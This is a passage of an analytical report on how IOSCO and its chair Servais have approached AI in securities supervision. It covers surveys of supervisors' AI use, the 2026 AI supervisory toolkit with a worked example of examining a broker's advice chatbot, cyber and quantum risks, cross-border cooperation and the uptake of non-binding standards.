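Servais also said in Dubrovnik that in 2025 such tools were moving "from experimentation to deployment" and that authorities "across the globe" were integrating AI into their supervisory work. IOSCO had no survey of its own to support this. For its March report, it had asked six self-regulatory organisations, but not its own members, about their use of AI. Four of the six said they used it in some way.

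The World Bank surveyed 27 financial authorities in emerging and developing economies, 17 of them in Africa, from 13 June to 25 July 2025, according to its data page. The survey closed less than six weeks before the speech. Only 11% of the authorities used AI to support core supervision, as China Daily's *Finance sector AI oversight encouraged* (October 2026) reported, and nearly half lacked adequate means to monitor AI in the firms they supervised.

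Eleven per cent of the 27 authorities surveyed is three. *Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision* (Boeddu, Feyen and colleagues, 2025), the World Bank's report on the survey, found that no African authority used AI for core tasks such as inspections or detecting anomalies, so the three were presumably among the ten authorities outside Africa. Many others used ordinary chatbots to draft and summarise documents, and many expected to launch AI tools for supervision within twelve months. The 11% figure was more than a year old when China Daily reported it, and the share may well have risen. The survey leaves out rich countries, including Belgium, and covers financial authorities in general, not just securities regulators.

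Figures that include advanced economies are higher but easy to misread. CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, a brief from a think tank housed at the World Bank, says that 85% of authorities in advanced economies use AI-powered suptech, against 53% in emerging and developing ones. Starling Insights' *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech* (2026) traces the 85% to a Cambridge report and describes it as the share using suptech of any kind, which would include a good deal of software without AI. S&P Global cites the same Cambridge report as showing that 2% of supervisory authorities had put generative AI into widespread use, while 30% of financial institutions reported broad deployment.

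By late 2026, the head of the US derivatives regulator had said that his agency was building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). In October, EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) reported that Britain's FCA was still considering whether AI should help its staff review cases. On 4 December, Davis's *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (2026) reported that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communications.

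Servais was therefore right that some authorities, including his own, had moved beyond experiments, but his claim went too far as a description of supervisors worldwide in 2025. Even at the FSMA, which has a dedicated team, one of the two tools he described in detail was still under development.

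## 2026: A toolkit for supervisors and the case for cooperation

Servais (2025) gave AI only a few sentences in *IOSCO Priorities in 2026*, a speech delivered by video on 8 December to a course for regulators at Harvard Law School. He said that AI would stay "at the top of our mind" and that IOSCO's work on it would focus on disclosures and governance. Both mostly concern individual firms, covering what clients learn about a system and who is responsible for it. The focus he described did not include herding or the dominance of a few suppliers, both of which he had warned about in Paris in 2024.

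In February the Board announced a toolkit for supervisors and "guidance for firms on disclosures and governance" in IOSCO's *2026 Work Program* (2026). In the interview that Eurofi (2026) published in March, Servais confirmed the toolkit but said only that IOSCO planned on "exploring issues" of governance and disclosure by firms. When IOSCO released the toolkit in May, it said its next step would be a review of industry practices, with a survey open until 26 June. The review could still lead to guidance, and it makes sense to find out what firms do before advising them. The work programme also allowed for some projects to run into 2027.

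### What the toolkit contains

IOSCO published its AI supervisory toolkit on 25 May 2026. The toolkit covers all types of AI, from older machine learning to agentic systems, at every stage from development to retirement. Servais said that supervisors needed "practical and proportionate tools" to assess new risks while supporting innovation and protecting investors, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026).

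Kris Nathanail, IOSCO's director for standards development, explained the thinking behind the toolkit in *IOSCO launch AI supervisory toolkit* (2026), an episode of IA talks AI, a podcast for British investment managers. IOSCO had considered whether its approach to supervision still suited generative and agentic AI, and concluded that it did. In her words, "the what is the same, the how has changed". A broker must still recommend suitable products and keep proper records, but a supervisor has to ask different questions to find out whether it does.

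The toolkit has three layers. The first sets out areas that may deserve attention, including governance, faulty models, risks to the market and cybersecurity, so that a supervisor with few staff can decide where to send them. The second has more detailed tools, with sample questions, for four of these areas: governance and risk management, outside suppliers, disclosure, and records and reporting. The third suggests indicators of how firms use AI and ways to collect the data. Nathanail said the second layer was for understanding one firm at one point in time, while the third should gradually build a picture of whole markets.

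The third layer could help with the macro risks missing from Servais's Harvard speech. If a regulator asks every fund manager which outside model each of its AI tools depends on, the regulator can count how many managers rely on the same model. But supervisors seldom run such surveys, according to IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026). They mostly collect data through regular reporting and inspections, and only a few can monitor trading in real time.

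Most of the members that answered IOSCO's survey also said they weren't using AI to support their monitoring. Servais had been more optimistic about this in Dubrovnik. In June, in a statement carried by Disruption Banking, he said suptech was becoming "an essential part of modern securities regulation". That claim is easier to defend, because suptech includes a lot of software that doesn't use AI.

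Some of the toolkit's wording is as soft as the 2021 guidance. For example, according to XBRL International's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* (2026), IOSCO recommends that regulators consider requiring firms to tell clients about AI that affects their results. The record-keeping tools are more concrete and include an inventory of the firm's AI systems and logs of their outputs. IOSCO also wants firms to have plans for continuing to operate when an AI system fails, which it treats as a matter of operational resilience.

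### Examining a broker's chatbot

Suppose a broker offers its clients a chatbot that recommends funds. The broker rents the underlying language model from an AI company, and the chatbot holds 10,000 conversations a month. A supervisor could use the toolkit to examine this case roughly as follows.

The supervisor first decides how closely to examine the chatbot. Nathanail described a risk matrix that accounts for how complex the system is, how much people oversee it and how badly it could affect clients or the firm. The chatbot is complex, talks to clients without an employee in between and influences where they put their savings, so it deserves a full examination. The same language model would deserve much less attention if the broker only used it to summarise internal memos.

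1. On governance, the examiner asks who approved the launch, what test results they saw and who can switch the chatbot off. She also interviews the senior manager responsible, because a signature means little if the person who signed didn't understand the tests.

2. On outside suppliers, she asks why the broker chose this AI company and how it finds out when the company changes the model. If the broker last tested the chatbot in January and the supplier updated the model in March, the test results may no longer apply.

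3. On disclosure, she opens an account and checks whether the broker tells clients, before they act on a recommendation, that it comes from software and what the software can't do.

4. On records, she checks that the chatbot is in the broker's inventory and asks for its logs. In one conversation, a client says she will need her €40,000 in two years for a deposit on a house, and the chatbot recommends a fund that holds only shares. The recommendation is unsuitable, since share prices could fall shortly before she needs the money.

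The examiner needs a sample of conversations because one bad answer doesn't show how common the problem is. If 2% of the chatbot's conversations contain unsuitable advice, about 200 clients a month receive it. A random sample of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance (0.98 to the 50th power) of including none of the unsuitable advice. With 200 conversations, that chance falls to just under 2%. Complete logs matter because they let the examiner draw the sample herself, which makes it harder for the broker to show her only good conversations.

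The logs record what the chatbot recommended but not why. The toolkit also covers the explainability of a system's logic, but a broker can hardly explain the logic of a language model it rents. The examiner can still judge the advice and the broker's controls. Nathanail said that supervisors would always expect "a human somewhere in the chain" and a way to shut the system down. No employee could approve 10,000 conversations a month in advance, so the human would probably review samples and take over difficult cases. The broker also needs enough staff to answer clients if it has to switch the chatbot off.

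Some investment managers were discussing whether the AI company should share responsibility for such mistakes. When the podcast's host raised the idea, Nathanail rejected it. The broker decides what data the model can access and how to use it, and she thought that shifting responsibility to the supplier would be "a mistake for everyone". Her position protects clients because they have one firm to complain to. It is harder on a small broker, which can't inspect the model and has little power to negotiate with a large AI company. It also doesn't address a fault that affects hundreds of brokers at once.

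The client could also have asked an ordinary public chatbot and received the same bad advice. When Nathanail tried this, she got a disclaimer that the answer was not financial advice. The host said he got guidance that looked reasonable to him, with no such disclaimer at the start. Nathanail said that regulators weren't ready to decide whether such answers count as advice, and that IOSCO could not go beyond the firms its members oversee. So a saver who finds the broker's chatbot too cautious can switch to one that no securities regulator examines.

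### Cyberattacks and quantum computing

Firms rated cybersecurity the highest risk in IOSCO's earlier survey. The toolkit's first layer includes it, but it is not one of the four areas for which the second layer supplies detailed tools. IOSCO partly made up for this by warning in the press release that AI "may materially accelerate threat evolution" and increase the speed and scale of existing kinds of attack. Verena Ross, the chair of the European Securities and Markets Authority, had given a similar warning a month earlier and said that her staff were contacting firms to assess their defences, according to Insurance Journal's *Europe’s Markets Watchdog Warns Cyber Threats Are Growing* (2026).

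Speed matters because attackers and defenders often learn of a software flaw at about the same time. A firm that checks its systems every three months could survive if attackers also needed months to exploit the flaw, but if AI lets them do it in a day, the firm could be exposed for most of a quarter. IOSCO said it was examining how its work on AI should reflect the need for "more continuous assessment and remediation".

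Servais had linked AI and cyber risk in his September 2025 speech in Paris, where he also discussed quantum computing. Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful time, but a powerful enough quantum computer could solve some of them. He said this was "not yet possible" but that the time to prepare had come. One reason to start early is that a thief can copy encrypted client records now and keep them until a quantum computer can decrypt them.

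IOSCO took a more urgent tone in its report on quantum risks, published on 19 November 2026. Seers and Lang (2026), in *Global Securities Watchdog Urges Immediate Action on Quantum Risks to Finance*, reported its warning that a quantum computer might undermine secure communications and other critical market functions within five years. IOSCO wanted firms to plan their move to encryption that resists quantum computers, test it, and involve their software and cloud suppliers. It expected the change to take many years at some firms and to be harder still for blockchains, where no single owner can order an upgrade. If both estimates are right, a firm that waits for a working quantum computer before it starts will be too late.

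### The case for cooperation

In the same Paris speech, Servais said that "AI knows no boundaries" and concluded that regulators must share good practices, harmonise standards and deal with cross-border risks together. At the Eurofi forum in September 2024, he had similarly announced "a new era of collaboration" that would include the FSB, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the OECD as well as IOSCO's members (Servais, 2024).

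Differing rules can allow regulatory arbitrage and raise firms' costs. A company could run an advice chatbot from a country with no rules on automated advice and offer it to savers in a stricter one, whose regulator could warn the public but not inspect the company. A broker active in ten countries might have to document the same chatbot in ten ways. Servais's example in the March 2026 interview concerned market structure, not AI or advice. He said that diverging rules could split up trading, which makes prices less informative and raises the cost of capital for companies. The argument is plausible for AI as well, but the example doesn't show that differing AI rules have already done harm.

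In the interview, Servais said that cooperation depends on shared objectives and on systems that work together, and "does not depend on identical rules". This is the argument for outcomes-based standards, which leave each country to choose its own rules. But he also said that countries will accept each other's rules only if they trust each other's supervisors and believe that those supervisors enforce the rules.

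Mark Uyeda, a commissioner of the SEC, the US securities regulator, gave a practical example on a Eurofi panel with Servais that month. Congress had extended share-trade reporting to directors and senior officers of foreign companies listed in the United States. The SEC then exempted those at companies from the European Economic Area, Switzerland, Chile, South Korea and some other places, because it found the disclosure rules there comparable. Comparing two countries' AI supervision would be much harder, because its quality depends on what examiners do inside firms, which an official can't judge by reading the rules.

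Servais made his most personal case for cooperation in an October 2025 lecture in Washington in memory of Michael Gill, a former official of the US derivatives regulator. He said that Belgium was a diplomatic compromise, which the great powers of 1830 accepted because all of them could live with it. Regulators should work in the same way, he said, and "cooperation does not mean uniformity". He went into most detail about crypto, where someone can issue a token in one country and trade it in another. He mentioned AI mainly as one of several new challenges that needed the same approach.

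The "recent AI governance framework" he mentioned in this lecture can't have been the toolkit, which was published seven months later. Finextra's *IOSCO publishes report on artificial intelligence in capital markets* reports that in March 2025 Lim, then chair of the Fintech Task Force, said only that IOSCO would next "consider, as appropriate" developing more tools or recommendations.

Nathanail was more specific about what countries could share. She said most seemed to be converging on the OECD's definition of an AI system, and that they could also agree on a common list of risks and ask firms broadly similar questions. She thought it unrealistic, and probably undesirable, to expect all their rules to match. Similar questions would save firms some work, because a broker could prepare one set of records for several regulators. But they wouldn't remove regulatory arbitrage, because two regulators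 can ask the same question and accept very different answers.

### Do countries adopt non-binding standards?

Servais told the Harvard course that there was "a strong buy-in" for IOSCO's standards because its members agree on them by consensus. His favourite evidence comes from outside AI. In 2023 IOSCO endorsed the International Sustainability Standards Board's standards for what companies should disclose about climate and other sustainability risks. By his count, more than 20 jurisdictions had taken them up after about a year. In September 2025 he put the number at 60, which he said was more than he would realistically have expected, according to Eurofi's *Exchange of views on the prospects of global regulatory coordination* (2025).

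That is an impressive number for voluntary standards. But Servais didn't explain whether "implemented" meant a law in force, a partial version or a plan. IOSCO also endorsed the standards but didn't write them, and some countries might have adopted them anyway because investors wanted comparable reports. The figure shows that voluntary standards can spread quickly, but it is hard to tell from it how much IOSCO contributed.

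Crypto is a closer comparison with AI, since IOSCO wrote the crypto recommendations itself and the technology was changing fast. In 2025 IOSCO reviewed how 20 jurisdictions had carried them out. Servais told the Harvard course that the reviewers had found progress, but also areas that needed "greater consistency and stronger enforcement". Such a review is better evidence than a count of adopters, because it can reveal that a country has passed a rule but doesn't enforce it.

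Countries also have more reason to act on crypto than on AI. The International Monetary Fund uses IOSCO's crypto recommendations when it assesses a country's financial sector, and IOSCO planned to begin regular reviews of them in 2026. Its work programme for the year lists no such review for AI. The Central Bank of Ireland passed on the toolkit and the industry survey within two weeks, in *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026), but this does not show that it uses the toolkit in inspections.

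Consensus may also help less than Servais suggests. Members readily accept a text that requires little of them, so wide agreement can be a sign that few will have to change anything. The toolkit should be judged by whether examiners ask its questions and act on bad answers. IOSCO could check this by asking each member how many inspections have used the toolkit and what examiners found.

### Simpler rules and the FSB's practices

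At the Eurofi panel, Uyeda was more concerned about rules that cost too much. He wanted regulators to review the many standards they had introduced after the financial crisis and identify "highly costly and burdensome regulations" that brought fewer benefits than expected. He said this was a priority for the United States during its G20 presidency in 2026. He was talking about regulation in general, not judging the toolkit or any rule about AI.

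Servais agrees with part of this. In Washington he praised Gill's efforts to simplify American rules as "smarter regulation" and said it took courage for regulators to "kill their darlings". But he described IOSCO as perhaps an exception, because it had always preferred principles to detailed rules, and at Harvard he added that any simplification should be "well calibrated". Even non-binding principles can be expensive once national regulators act on them. For example, a broker that has to log every chatbot conversation must pay for storage and staff even if the request began as a suggested question rather than a rule.

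IOSCO wrote its toolkit for supervisors of capital markets, while the FSB's 12 sound practices on AI, issued in October 2026, are for financial institutions, including banks. According to CMS's *Insights on Artificial Intelligence*, the FSB's consultation, open until 22 July, covered governance across a whole organisation and the stages of developing and using AI, with case studies from real firms. A broker could build its controls from the FSB's practices, and an examiner could use IOSCO's questions to check them. If IOSCO also produces the guidance for firms that it announced in February, the broker will have three non-binding international texts on AI governance to follow, including the 2021 guidance.
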